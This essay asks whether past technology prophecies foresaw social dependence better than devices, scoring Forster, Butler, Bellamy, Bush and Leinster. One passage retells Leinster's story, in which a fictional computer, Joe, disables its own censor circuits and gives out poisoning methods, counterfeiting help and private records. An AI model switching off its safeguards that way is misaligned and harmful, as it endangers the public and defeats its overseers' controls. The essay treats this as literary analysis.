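# Do technology prophecies foresee dependence better than they foresee devices?

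## What does it mean to foresee dependence but not the device?

A technology prophecy is a vivid, concrete account of a future technology, told as a story or an essay and without probabilities. In one example, Murray Leinster's story *A Logic Named Joe* (1946), a technician refuses to switch off the computers that serve the whole country, protesting that without them "we go back to a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run". The story appeared when only a handful of electronic computers existed.

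A "logic" in the story is a household set that looks like a television receiver with keys instead of dials. It connects to the "tank", a big building full of relays (electromechanical switches) and recorded facts, and the tanks connect to one another across the country. The system depends on an imaginary "Carson Circuit" that can select any one of an almost unlimited number of other circuits, and nobody ever built one. The Computer History Museum likens the logic to a personal computer, and one could generously call the tank a data centre, so Leinster was more wrong about the mechanism than about the general form. The technician's fear is a closer match, and anyone who has sat through a long network outage will recognise it.

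Such stories suggest that people who write about technology decades ahead usually get both the device and the infrastructure wrong, but are more often right that people will come to depend on whatever ends up doing the job. The device is the particular machine or product that does the job, and the infrastructure is the shared system behind the devices, with its networks, suppliers, owners and upkeep. The usual example is E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909). Because the claim is a comparison, one correctly predicted machine or one failed prophecy of dependence does not refute it. A lower hit rate for dependence than for devices, across a fair body of forecasts, would refute it. A hit rate is the share of judged forecasts that came true, and a forecast is any statement about the future that somebody can later compare with what happened, including a line of dialogue in a magazine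 story.

### Function, device, infrastructure, social effect

Suppose a writer in 1950 tried to predict how people would pay for groceries in 2026. She could predict the function, which is the job to be done regardless of what does it, by saying that shoppers will pay without coins or notes. She could predict the device and guess a thumbprint reader at the till, though most shoppers actually use a card or a phone. She could predict the infrastructure and guess a single state bank with one ledger, though commercial banks, card networks, terminal makers and phone companies actually split the work and the fees. Or she could predict the social effect, which is any change in how people live or how institutions work, by saying that shops will stop keeping change, banks will close branches, and each purchase will leave a record that a lender or a detective might want to see.

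She would be wrong about the thumbprint and the state bank but right about the cashless shopper and the closed branch, possibly in the same paragraph. We can't say whether she "predicted contactless payment" until the person asking picks one of the four predictions.

A prediction's level of detail matters as much as its subject. "Some sort of card" is an easier guess than "a plastic card with a chip in it", and "people will worry about privacy" is an easier guess than "lenders will buy purchase records". Writers tend to describe machines in detail and societies loosely, which gives their social forecasts an advantage unrelated to foresight.

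### Three tests of dependence

Dependence is one social effect among many, and it is a narrower idea than popularity. A society depends on a technology when the technology is widely used and losing it would cause great harm because the alternatives, or the skills for using them, have disappeared.

Card payment comes close to passing this test in some countries. Most shoppers use it, a network failure stops sales at the till, and cash is no longer a ready substitute because the shop holds no float, the nearest cash machine has closed, and the cashier has little practice at counting out change. Where shops still keep a full cash drawer, the same failure is only an inconvenience.

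Each test rules something out. Nearly everybody uses an umbrella, but someone who loses one just gets wet. Losing pacemakers could kill the people who wear them, but they are too few for the loss to threaten the running of society. Everyone in a four-storey office may take the lift every day, but when it breaks most of them can still take the stairs.

Leinster covered all three in a page. The narrator says of logics that "Everybody's got 'em". The technician then lists what would stop if the tank were shut down: the computing for every business office, the distribution of 94 per cent of telecast programmes, weather reports, plane schedules, job notices and the record of every business agreement. Finally, the narrator lists what logics have replaced, from typewriters and reference libraries to filing clerks and messengers. Few prophecies are so complete. Many predict wide use and leave the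 reader to infer the rest, and a judge who scores those as prophecies of dependence is being too generous.

### Bell's point events

The American sociologist Daniel Bell came closest to giving the claim a theory. In the 1960s he chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, a project of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and in books published in 1973 and 1976 he distinguished prediction from forecasting. As Seeger and Davison-Vecchione (2023) explain in *Daniel Bell, Social Forecasting, and Science Fiction*, prediction for Bell deals with "point events", such as who will win an election or a war. Forecasting deals with structures that have a high degree of continuity, such as the spread of people across occupations or the way a society educates its young.

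Bell thought events were harder to forecast than large structural changes because each event is "the intersect of social vectors", where many forces and interests meet. An observer can estimate the strength of each force to some extent, but cannot work out how they will combine. Structural changes, such as the move from a rural to an urban society, build up gradually and are difficult to reverse, so an observer can identify them while they are happening. Even then, Bell expected to miss the exact details of the later arrangements. He thought such a forecast could offer an "agenda of questions" that a society would have to face.

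Bell had politics in mind, so extending his point from elections to devices is an inference, though a natural one. Which payment gadget wins depends on patents, prices, a regulator's ruling and one retailer's decision to install the readers, a combination that occurs only once. The wish to pay without carrying cash existed throughout. If devices behave like point events and dependence behaves like a structure, it follows that prophecies foresee dependence better than they foresee devices.

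Bell was more cautious about predicting social change than this suggests, and not quite consistent. In his introduction to *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of *Daedalus*, he complained that public attention had focused on gadgets. Forecasters had once promised a daily facsimile newspaper that would come out of the television set. It never arrived, although people now read newspapers on screens. Bell wrote that the social future was "relatively easy" to predict, because pressure on cities, universities and privacy was already visible and would last to the end of the century. But in *Towards the Post-industrial Society* (Bell, 1973), an extract from the introduction to his best-known book, he considered social forecasting both the most important kind and extremely difficult, because it involves so many variables, most of them imprecise. In his introduction to Herman Kahn and Anthony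 Wiener's *The Year 2000*, he also wrote that almost no earlier prophets had any notion of how the parts of a society fit together.

Bell's own 1967 forecast about computers is a fair test of the claim, because its parts can be judged separately. He expected a national computer utility, with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices connected to giant central machines, offering library services, retail ordering and billing. He was right about the functions and half right about the device, since people do use these services through a screen at home, but mostly one they also carry around. His forecast of the infrastructure was wrong in scale by several orders of magnitude. It was also wrong about ownership, since no single utility appeared, although much computing has since moved back into very large central buildings. Bell also expected computers to change organisations and intellectual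 life more than people's daily lives, but people now bank, shop, find their way and look for partners through a phone. Although he was a theorist of structures, he foresaw what computers would do and underestimated how much ordinary people would come to depend on them. This is the opposite of what the claim would lead us to expect.

Admirers point to Bell's larger record. *Why Daniel Bell Keeps Getting It Right*, a 1999 review in the Los Angeles Times, judged his picture of a society that lives by services and knowledge "essentially correct". It was, but that is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because in the 1967 essay Bell already described the shift from goods to services as something that had happened. Predicting that a visible trend will continue deserves some credit, but less than predicting a trend that nobody can yet see.

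### Asimov, Heinlein and the traffic jam

Science-fiction writers came to nearly the opposite view, that a device is easier to foresee than its social effects. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole traced their remarks in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (2025). Isaac Asimov wrote in 1953 that it was "easy to predict an automobile in 1880" and "very hard to predict a traffic problem". Robert Heinlein complained in 1966 that many people had foreseen the success of the horseless carriage, but that he knew of no writer, of fiction or nonfiction, who had foreseen what it would do to courtship and sex in America. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois said that most science fiction could predict the car, some could predict the drive-in cinema, and hardly any could predict what the drive-in would do to teenagers.

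Asimov imagined three writers of the late nineteenth century who each have the idea of a motor car. All The Tropes' *Asimov's Three Kinds of Science Fiction*, a fan-wiki page, reproduces the passage. The first writer describes the engine and its inventor's struggles. The second uses the car to rescue a kidnapped girl. The third starts with a country already full of cars, with an oil industry, paved highways, suburbs and rising road deaths, and asks what anyone can do about the deaths. Asimov called this third kind social science fiction and thought it the most demanding. In a 1965 essay, quoted in the Physics Forums post *Asimov on science fiction*, he argued that predicting the parking problem mattered more than predicting the car.

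Some evidence backs them. An 1899 newspaper article, transcribed by the State Historical Society of Iowa, predicted that every man would have his own automobile, and that streets without horses would be so clean and noiseless that nobody would need the countryside for rest. It was right about the device and its spread but got the social effect almost backwards. In *Science Fiction*, an essay from a University of Chicago lecture, Heinlein (1959) listed fourteen things that readers credited the genre with foreseeing. Thirteen are machines, from the submarine to radar, and the other is totalitarian government. A contributor to Scientific American's *Science Fiction* similarly complained that many stories of the 1950s gave galactic empires the social customs of the Eisenhower years, with heroes still smoking cigarettes.

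The weak point in Asimov's remark is the word "easy". He was writing in 1953, when cars were already common, about imagined forecasters in 1880. Real forecasters did worse than he imagined. In 1892, 74 prominent people gave their views on life a century later, and according to a Federal Highway Administration history, none came anywhere near foreseeing the future of the car and the highway. One expected people to call for a blimp as they then called for a buggy. Another expected electric carriages to replace horses, which was right about the function and plausible about the device, and a more lenient judge might have given that prediction some credit.

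The writers' own fiction also counts against them. Asimov gave his robots "positronic brains" after reading about the positron, the electron's antimatter counterpart, and later conceded that such a brain would destroy itself, because positrons and electrons annihilate one another. He cared about how people would live with intelligent machines once these were common, and what safety rules the machines would need, which people still ask today. Heinlein's story "Solution Unsatisfactory" (1941) predicted radioactive dust instead of a bomb, but correctly foresaw that no country could keep its monopoly and that every country would live at the mercy of the others. John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding*, counted nine prophecies in the story and thought that seven had already come true.

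Heinlein was unimpressed by the count. A world war was on, physicists everywhere knew about uranium-235, and two well-informed friends had told him what it might do. He compared himself to a man who looks out of a train window, sees another train coming on the same track and predicts a wreck. The device he predicted most accurately, the remote-control manipulator in the story *Waldo*, came from an article he read in *Popular Mechanics* in 1918, about a man with wasted muscles who built levers to do his lifting. Devices seem easiest to foresee when someone has already begun to develop them.

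The two camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest. A traffic jam is a side effect of many people using cars at once, on streets laid out for other purposes. Dependence means that people cannot live as they do without the car, as with a household thirty miles from work that has no railway and no shop within walking distance. A prophet could foresee that household's dependence and still miss the traffic jam, the parking problem and the back row of the drive-in. The 1899 article came close to doing so. It predicted that every man would have his own car and that the bicycle would be used only for sport, which amounts to wide use and the decline of an alternative, but it got the noise exactly wrong.

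### Evidence that would decide it

Famous prophecies cannot settle whether forecasters foresee dependence better than devices, because people remember them for the parts that came true. Heinlein compared science fiction to a racetrack tout who gave every customer a different horse and so had a winner in every race. He said the genre had predicted so many futures that some were bound to arrive. A fair test needs forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out, such as the set the historian George Wise scored, and it must include the failed ones, including predictions of dependence that never came about.

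A judge would then have to split each forecast into its four objects, mark them separately, require the same level of detail from the social part as from the mechanical part, and record when the forecast was made. According to the encyclopedia article *Social Forecasting*, the sociologist William Ogburn held that inventions usually come before their social effects, and that the lag gives people time to see the effects coming. A forecast of dependence on the telephone made in 1870 should therefore count differently from one made in 1910, when the wires were already up. If forecasts of dependence still came true more often than forecasts of devices, the claim would stand. If forecasts of devices did better, Asimov and Heinlein would have the stronger case. If forecasts of dependence did well but forecasts of side effects such as traffic did badly, each camp would be right about its own examples.

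Even accurate hit rates would miss part of Heinlein's complaint, though. He said that nobody forecast the change in courtship, and a forecast that nobody made cannot lower anyone's hit rate. Testing that claim means starting from the devices, dependences and side effects that did arrive and counting how many of each someone had predicted.

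## What did Forster and other early prophets get right and wrong?

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), civilisation has moved underground, each person has a small private room, and one worldwide Machine supplies everybody's air, food, light, music and conversation. Vashti, a lecturer, is happy there, but her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the Earth, longs to see the surface. He climbs out without a permit, and the Machine's repair tubes drag him back. Years later the Machine breaks down and the people of the underground cities die. Close reading shows which parts of this prophecy came true, as it does for prophecies by Samuel Butler, Edward Bellamy, Vannevar Bush and Murray Leinster.

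### The room and what comes into it

In Forster's story, Vashti lives in a six-sided, windowless room with an armchair and a reading desk, where buttons bring her food, clothes, music, literature and a hot bath. Forster explains that the previous civilisation had misunderstood transport and used it "for bringing people to things, instead of for bringing things to people". That reversal has largely happened. Groceries, cooked meals and films now come to the house, and some people work entirely from their bedrooms. But people still live above ground in homes of many shapes and open windows for air, and bicycle couriers make the deliveries that Forster assigned to tubes. People can also choose the size of their beds, while Vashti can't have the smaller one she wants because every bed in the world is the same size and adding another size would require "vast alterations in the Machine".

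When Vashti says she feels unwell, Kuno telegraphs her doctor. A large apparatus drops from the ceiling, lays a thermometer on her heart and cools her forehead, and the doctor remotely puts medicine into her mouth. Today a doctor may well see a patient by video, and surgeons have occasionally operated over long distances with robot arms, but nobody has such an apparatus in the bedroom ceiling.

Vashti consults the Book of the Machine on any question to find out which button to press. It is a richly bound printed volume and the only book in her room. Page 1367 lists the air-ship times, and page 422,327,483 contains the rule that parents' duties end at birth. A volume of that length would be about ten kilometres thick even on thin Bible paper, yet Vashti holds it in her hands and kisses it. Forster was presumably joking about the length, but he wanted one place where a person could look up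 anything and could picture it only as a printed book.

Search engines and chatbots now answer the kinds of questions that Forster's characters take to the Book. Forster was also wrong about who supplies the answers, because a Central Committee publishes the Book, whereas a search engine sorts through pages by millions of authors. His minor prediction of a machine that produces poetry has held up better, since language models now write verse on request. Their rhymes are usually sound, while people in the story complain when the machine's rhymes go wrong.

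### Talking through the blue plate

The opening pages of Forster's "The Machine Stops" have aged best. Vashti holds a round plate, and after fifteen seconds it glows and she and her son can see each other. She tells him he is slow. She uses a knob to shut out all other callers, and she knows several thousand people. When she turns the knob off after three minutes, the calls she has missed come in all at once, from people asking what the new food is like and whether she has had any ideas lately. She gives a ten-minute lecture on Australian music to an audience who sit in their own armchairs and see and hear her "fairly well".

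Forster described video calls, a do-not-disturb setting, piles of unread messages, online lectures and inflated lists of friends, all of which now exist. People also now make Kuno's complaint that he can see something like his mother in the plate but cannot see her. Forster adds that the Machine did not transmit nuances of expression, and that people had long ago accepted something "good enough".

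Most of the communication equipment in Forster's story was ordinary in 1909, and he mainly extended its reach. Vashti hears her friends by telephone and speaking tube, an electric bell announces them, and written messages travel by pneumatic post, which blows canisters through pipes. Forster was not the first to add a picture either. A forum post about Leinster on the Scanalyst site quotes a Mark Twain story of 1898 in which a "telelectroscope", connected to the world's telephones, lets people everywhere watch distant events and discuss them.

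Forster did worse when he reasoned from what a technology does to how people would behave. He expected people who could talk by screen to give up travelling, since Peking would be just like Shrewsbury. In the story, air-ships still run on a perfect timetable, mostly empty, because keeping the service going is easier than stopping it. Vashti's ship carries eight or ten passengers, and she asks the attendant to cover the window because she gets no ideas from the Himalayas. Aeroplanes have since replaced airships, and airlines carry more than four billion passengers a year, many of them going to see people they also talk to on screens. The closest match to Forster's empty ships came during the Covid-19 pandemic, when some airlines flew nearly empty planes to keep their airport slots. In the story, earlier aviators had also tried and failed to keep pace with the sun by flying west, but Concorde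 outran it on scheduled flights in the 1970s.

His account of private life is no more accurate, since none of the practices he describes has become normal. People in the story never touch, and Vashti is outraged when an air-ship attendant puts out a hand to stop her falling. Public nurseries raise the children, a committee decides who may become a father, and the authorities kill infants who look likely to grow strong.

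### One Machine that nobody understands

In Forster's story, a single Central Committee runs the Machine, and a single central power station in France drives it. Its wires run "under the seas, beneath the roots of the mountains". Undersea cables do carry most of the data that passes between continents, but telegraph cables had crossed the Atlantic since 1866, so in 1909 this was closer to a fact than a forecast. The single Machine has no counterpart today. The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, and other organisations supply water, power and food, so a video service can fail without cutting off the water. In the story nearly everything fails together. The exception is the door of Vashti's room, which "worked on a simple hinge of its own" and still opens at the end, so Forster evidently understood the value of a part that works independently.

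An automatic system called the Mending Apparatus does the repairs. Its long white tubes close the hole that Kuno made in a tunnel, then come up the shaft and drag him down, along with the surrounding ferns and brushwood. When sighing noises spoil Vashti's music, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the defect shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee and learns that it accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether others have complained, and that committee refuses to answer. Eventually it admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending.

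In Forster's story, the people who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, and each of their successors has mastered a portion, but the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. This accurately describes a modern network, where nobody understands a phone call all the way from the chip in the handset to the cable on the seabed. Forster concluded that the system would therefore become impossible to repair, but this has not happened. People still repair networks with tools and manuals, and they talk to one another. Ships' crews, for example, haul up broken cables and splice them. Networks also don't rely on one self-directing repair system that could itself break.

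The collapse begins with small faults. The music sighs, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks. People complain at first, then get used to it, until Vashti accepts the sigh as part of the melody. One night, beds worldwide fail to appear when people summon them. The light dims and the air turns foul. Then the communication system stops without warning, and the silence alone kills thousands who have heard the Machine's hum since birth.

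Forster's story is the most complete prophecy of the five by the three tests of dependence (wide use, great harm from loss, and missing alternatives). Everybody uses the Machine, and losing it is fatal. Forster gives the most attention to the alternatives, which people give up willingly. A man drops his Book on the way to the air-ship, where the floor does not lift it back to him as it would in the rooms. He finds his arm too weak to pick it up and leaves it there. Later the authorities abolish respirators, without which nobody dares visit the surface. Most people accept this quietly, since anyone curious about the Earth can listen to a gramophone. Lecturers find that a talk on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from earlier talks on the sea.

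Judged strictly, Forster's ending is still wrong. No outage has ended a civilisation, and networks that fail usually come back within hours or days. Forster also left humanity a way to survive, since Kuno has met people living on the surface, hidden in the mist and the ferns. His claim is therefore narrower than the story's reputation suggests. A society that has given up its alternatives cannot survive the loss of its one system, though people who kept them can. Modern societies have given up some alternatives but do not depend on a single system.

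Forster's sources help to explain what he got right and wrong. According to Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021), he was answering the utopian novels of H. G. Wells, probably *A Modern Utopia* (1905), which has a single world state. He took the telephones, gramophones and air-ships from Edwardian life, but the single Machine and its Committee probably came from Wells's book. That would explain why the infrastructure is the least accurate part of the story, because he needed a single Machine for his argument when nothing in 1909 suggested one was coming.

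### What recent readers credit him with

Most modern praise for Forster is for the functions he foresaw. When HiLoBooks serialised his story in 2015, its editors repeated the view of science fiction scholars that he had predicted the internet and instant messaging. Crediting him with instant messaging is generous, since the Machine uses bells and speaking tubes. In *Disconnect*, writing about the enforced isolation of the pandemic, Perkowitz likened the Machine to a combination of the Web, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections), online ordering and delivery, and telemedicine. The comparison is fair for functions, but it counts against Forster on infrastructure, because he imagined a single system and Perkowitz's list combines several with different owners.

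Others read Forster's story for its account of reliance. Pinheiro's (2026) *The Age of Forgetting*, a science fiction story that grew out of a tribute to Forster, describes a humanity that entrusted nearly all its needs, decisions and relationships to the Machine and then could not survive without it. Interesting Literature also calls Forster's story an analysis of over-reliance on technology and eventual subordination to it. Readers can agree that this is Forster's theme without agreeing that people today would be as helpless as Vashti. Whether they would be is a much harder question, and it is the one that matters for a hit rate.

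### Could people destroy their machines?

Butler worried about the same subordination 46 years before Forster, and he predicted almost no devices. *Darwin Among the Machines*, his letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, appeared in June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. It described machines as a new kingdom of living things, in which people do what natural selection does among animals, by building the useful designs and dropping the others. Butler argued that people are creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that in time man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought the machines would probably treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed and repair them and to build new ones.

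Butler argues that people depend on machines by demanding that every machine be destroyed at once, without exception. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he answers, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Leinster's technician, who dares not shut down the tank, is in the position Butler described 83 years earlier. In the satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler expanded the letter into a learned treatise that persuades the Erewhonians to destroy every machine less than 271 years old, which they do after a civil war that is said to have killed half of them.

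Butler deserves less credit as a forecaster than this suggests. The dare describes his own time, 1863, and it is hard to get wrong because he defined machines so broadly. He counted the lever as a machine, and the treatise in *Erewhon* adds knives and clothes before it claims that people without any of them would be extinct in six weeks. In that sense people have depended on machines since the Stone Age. He made few actual predictions. He said machines in general would get smaller, which was right about computers. He also said watches might drive clocks to extinction, which has not happened, although many people now check the time on a phone and own neither. His central forecast, that machines will one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", has not come true so far, and he gave it no date. He said nothing about infrastructure. He was extrapolating from Darwin and the steam engine,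 neither of which suggested a network.

### Music by wire

In Forster's 1909 story, the first thing to go wrong is the music. Bellamy's *Looking Backward From 2000 to 1887*, published in 1888, had presented a similar music service as one of the pleasures of the year 2000. Its narrator, Julian West, falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000. His hostess, Edith Leete, shows him a printed programme for the day, touches one or two screws on the wall, and fills the room with an organ anthem played live in a hall elsewhere in the city. Telephone lines connect several such halls to every house that pays a small fee, and every household pays it. Four concerts run at any one time, day and night, and a receiver at the head of each bed lets the sleepless listen. West says that his own century would have considered this "the limit of human felicity".

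Bellamy predicted the function remarkably well. People do have music at home, at any hour, to suit any mood, for a small fee. He was partly right about the infrastructure, since the music comes from a distant supplier over a shared network. An introduction to a later edition, reproduced by Project Gutenberg, describes this part of the book as "almost a hundred per cent realized" by radio and notes that national radio hook-ups did use telephone lines.

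Streaming is a closer match than radio, because the listener pays and chooses. But Bellamy missed that the music would be recorded, that the catalogue would hold millions of recordings instead of four concerts, and that international companies would run the service instead of the city. Recorded music was available to him, since Edison had invented the phonograph in 1877, but he passed over it. He also had a model for live music by telephone, because visitors to an exhibition in Paris had listened to the Opéra down telephone lines in 1881.

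In Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, Edith Leete explains that some people still learn instruments for their own amusement, but that nobody would call it music next to the professional kind. Bellamy came close to describing dependence here, since everyone uses the service and a skill is fading, but he saw both as good news. Public kitchens also cook the Leetes' food, public laundries wash their clothes, and Mrs. Leete says there is no housework to do. Nobody asks what would happen if the kitchen closed or the wire carrying the music broke. Bellamy was right that most households would manage without servants, but he expected shared services to replace them, and private washing machines and cookers mostly did so instead.

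Bellamy's novel also contains a "credit card", which admirers like to mention. A clerk deducts each purchase from the holder's yearly share of the national income, in a country that has abolished money and owns all the capital. Like a modern credit card, it replaces cash, but the holder doesn't borrow from a bank. Bellamy based his forecast on his belief in cooperation as much as on the telephone, and the cooperative part failed.

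### Two libraries, eight months apart

Bush and Leinster make the most useful comparison, because they wrote at almost the same time about the same job and had the same parts to work with. Bush directed the American government's office for wartime research. In *As We May Think*, published in *The Atlantic Monthly* in July 1945, Bush (1945) proposed a machine for scholars who could no longer keep up with what their colleagues published. His "memex" is a desk with slanting screens on top, a keyboard, and a store of microfilm at one end. The owner buys books and newspapers on film and drops them in. If the owner added 5,000 pages a day, the store would take hundreds of years to fill.

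The memex was new in the way it connected documents. Its owner puts two pages side by side on the screens and taps a key, and the machine joins them permanently, so that either page can call up the other. A chain of joined pages is a "trail". Bush's example is a man who wonders why the short Turkish bow beat the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopaedia article to a history book, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and adds a page of his own. Years later, he calls up the trail during a conversation, photographs it and gives the copy to a friend, who puts it into another memex.

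Anybody who has followed a chain of links on the Web will recognise the function. Bush may have helped cause it as well as foreseen it, since the computing pioneers Douglas Engelbart and Ted Nelson both credited his essay. But trails on a memex belong to its owner, whereas authors make Web links for everybody. Bush also promised that trails would not fade, and Web links often break.

Nobody sold a memex, and Bush's description of it leaves out almost all the infrastructure. Film arrives by post, for a cent's postage on the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and users pass trails from hand to hand. Bush had what he needed to do better, since elsewhere in the essay he describes an automatic telephone exchange that picks out one line in a million, a department store where cards at the counter trigger entries in a central record, and television, which shows pictures at a distance. He said that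 someone could presumably operate the memex from afar, but he didn't develop the idea.

The memex's design may reflect who funded Bush's earlier work. According to Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded*, the memex grew out of MIT experiments on retrieving business records quickly, funded by Eastman Kodak and the National Cash Register company. The companies paid for research on film and office machines, and Bush combined the two in a desk. He also seems not to have known that Emanuel Goldberg had patented a record-searching device in 1931.

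Bush argued that a prophecy "has substance" if it extends what people already know, and that anyone who starts from the unknown is just guessing. He conceded that his method ignored inventions not yet made, which might speed up progress as violently as the vacuum tube had. He expected calculating machines to become at least a hundred times faster, but never thought of storing the library in one.

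His rule worked well for predicting what machines would do. He foresaw a typewriter that takes dictation, and a walnut-sized camera that a scientist would wear on the forehead, with film for a hundred exposures. The only fantastic thing about the camera, he wrote, was the idea of taking so many pictures. People now take thousands on their phones, so even here he underestimated how much people would use the machine, though not what it could do. He predicted the limits of machines badly. He wrote that for mature thought there was "no mechanical substitute", but AI systems now discover new mathematics. In fairness, Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, looked for a work from before 2017 that clearly described the path from popular chatbots to such systems, and could not find one.

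Bush says almost nothing about dependence. He mentions that some complex businesses could hardly operate without punched-card machines, but this is an observation about 1945, not a prediction. Near the end he hopes that a memex user may recover "the privilege of forgetting" whatever the machine can find again. He presents this as a benefit, though a sceptic would call it the loss of a skill. He never considers what a scholar would do if the memex broke down.

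Leinster published *A Logic Named Joe* in March 1946, eight months after Bush's article. In the story, the machine in the living room, called a logic, stores nothing itself. It sends a request to a remote "tank" and shows the answer on its screen. This is much closer to what people have now, and it is the clearest exception to the idea that prophets miss the infrastructure. Leinster started from the telephone and the television, which already connected homes to a central exchange or studio, while Bush started from a scholar's desk. The Scanalyst post credits the story with a global network, but the tanks connect only "all over the country".

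Leinster also foresaw the trouble such a system could cause. One logic, Joe, leaves the assembly line with a fault too small for any gauge to detect, and switches off the censor circuits to improve the service. Logics everywhere then answer any question. One explains how to poison a wife with green shoe polish, another gives a fourteen-year-old an excellent counterfeiting machine, and there are fifty-four more robberies than usual in the next 24 hours. Another new service gives people's ages, debts and arrests to anyone who punches in a name. Content filters, people who get round them, and websites that sell personal details are all familiar now.

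Leinster was wrong about how reliable the machine would be. His logics cannot lie or make a mistake, whereas chatbots do get facts wrong. The cure is also too easy, because the narrator ends the trouble by carrying one faulty set down to the cellar. But Leinster showed the technology developing without a plan. The Logics Company added a screen to a business service "for speed", found out that it had made logics, and was still discovering what they could do after everybody had bought one.

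### Marks for the five

Leinster, Forster and Butler all wrote about dependence, and all three wrote to alarm or amuse. Bellamy was recommending a society and Bush a research programme, and neither asked what would happen if the machine stopped. This suggests that a writer's purpose matters as much as foresight. Imagining the loss of the machine helps an author who needs a disaster but weakens an advocate's case. If that is right, famous warnings will mention dependence more often than forecasts in general do, which is another reason to use a sample that was not picked by hand.

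Scores also depend on who gives them. Yu scored well-known fiction about AI separately for how people build it, what it can do and how people use it. The top-scoring work, Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, got 8.5 out of ten for use, 6.8 for building and 4.7 for abilities. Another reader could easily score it a point or two higher or lower in each category. The scores below are for how well each author's predictions match the world of 2026, and they are no more exact than Yu's.

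| Author | Function | Device | Infrastructure | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler (1863, 1872) | Hardly any named | Smaller machines right, extinct clocks wrong | None described | Stated plainly, but as a fact about his own time |
| Bellamy (1888) | Right on music at home and payment without cash | Wrong: live players on a telephone line | Partly right: a distant supplier and a fee, but run by the city | Wide use and fading skill described, loss never considered |
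| Forster (1909) | Right on remote talk, lectures and home delivery | Hand-held screen roughly right, printed Book and air-ships wrong | Wrong: one Machine, one Committee, automatic repair | Fullest account of the five, with a collapse that has not happened |
| Bush (1945) | Right on linked documents and dictation | Wrong: a microfilm desk | Missing: film goes by post | Almost absent |
| Leinster (1946) | Right on search, video calls and filters | Roughly right: a screen with keys, though built from relays | Closest of the five: home terminals and linked central stores | Right on the difficulty of shutting down |

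## Does the pattern hold when forecasts are not hand-picked?

People still read Butler, Bellamy, Forster, Bush and Leinster because parts of their work seem to have come true, so they are not a random sample. This selection alone could produce the pattern, even if prophets are not especially good at foreseeing dependence.

Suppose 100 people each write a prophecy. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being right about the device and a 10 per cent chance of being right about dependence, and success at one does not change the odds of success at the other. On average, the results look like this:

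| | Device right | Device wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence right | 1 | 9 |
| Dependence wrong | 9 | 81 |

Readers who remember only the ten prophecies in the top row will notice that all ten foresaw dependence and nine missed the device. They will conclude that writers understand people better than machines, although the writers as a group were equally bad at predicting dependence and devices.

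Nine of the ten prophecies that got the device right missed dependence, so readers who remember only those ten will agree with Asimov and Heinlein. Readers who remember all 19 prophecies that got something right will see a trade-off, because 18 of them got only one of the two right. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox: two unrelated traits look opposed when a sample includes only cases with at least one of them.

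Readers probably select for both devices and human consequences. Lists of inventions that science fiction "predicted" favor devices. Literary reputation probably favors human consequences, because readers of old stories are charmed by machines that turned out wrong but bored by unconvincing people.

Even for a single author, the choice of book can change how accurate the forecasts seem. H. G. Wells's novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) has a European war break out in 1940 after an incident at Danzig, very close to what happened. Fred Charles Iklé, a sociologist and defence strategist, quoted the passage in *Daedalus* and added that later events had not borne out the rest of the novel's ideas. So in that novel Wells was right about a point event and wrong about the structure, the reverse of what Bell's theory would suggest. But according to *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, The Wilson Quarterly's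 summary of an article by Paul Crabtree, about 80 per cent of the dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right.

Futurists can choose which of their own forecasts to publicise. The programmer Dan Luu pointed out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 per cent of them right still has 20 successes to advertise. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a reputation for being right 86 per cent of the time, based on a tally of 147 predictions that his business partner Peter Diamandis repeated. Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7 per cent, had come true.

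### Claims without dates or thresholds

Vagueness adds a second bias, because a forecast with no date can come true at any time but can never be marked wrong. If a claim has a 5 per cent chance of coming true in any given decade, the chance that it has come true is about 40 per cent after one century and about 64 per cent after two. A judge who waits long enough will therefore count most such claims as correct, however little the forecaster knew.

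Dates made a large difference to Kurzweil's score. Luu marked him wrong for predicting a voice-operated typewriter by 1985 and translating telephones in the early 2000s. People now dictate to their phones and translate conversations with them, so a judge would probably have to mark both predictions right if they had no dates. Forecasters can also change a date. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When that didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

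A missing threshold has a similar effect. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an essay by a charitable funder, gives an example from 1964. The forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people or billions. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to score, and it was a few per cent too high.

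Forster's story has neither a date nor a threshold, so its score depends on how a judge reads it. On a loose reading, Forster correctly predicted that people would come to rely on machines for company, information and supplies, and would suffer when the machines failed. On a strict reading, he wrongly predicted that nearly everyone would get food, air, light and conversation from one system, could not live without it, and would die when it failed. A judge applying the three tests of dependence might give him half a mark, finding that use is widespread and that a long failure of today's networks would do great harm, but that the alternatives have only partly gone.

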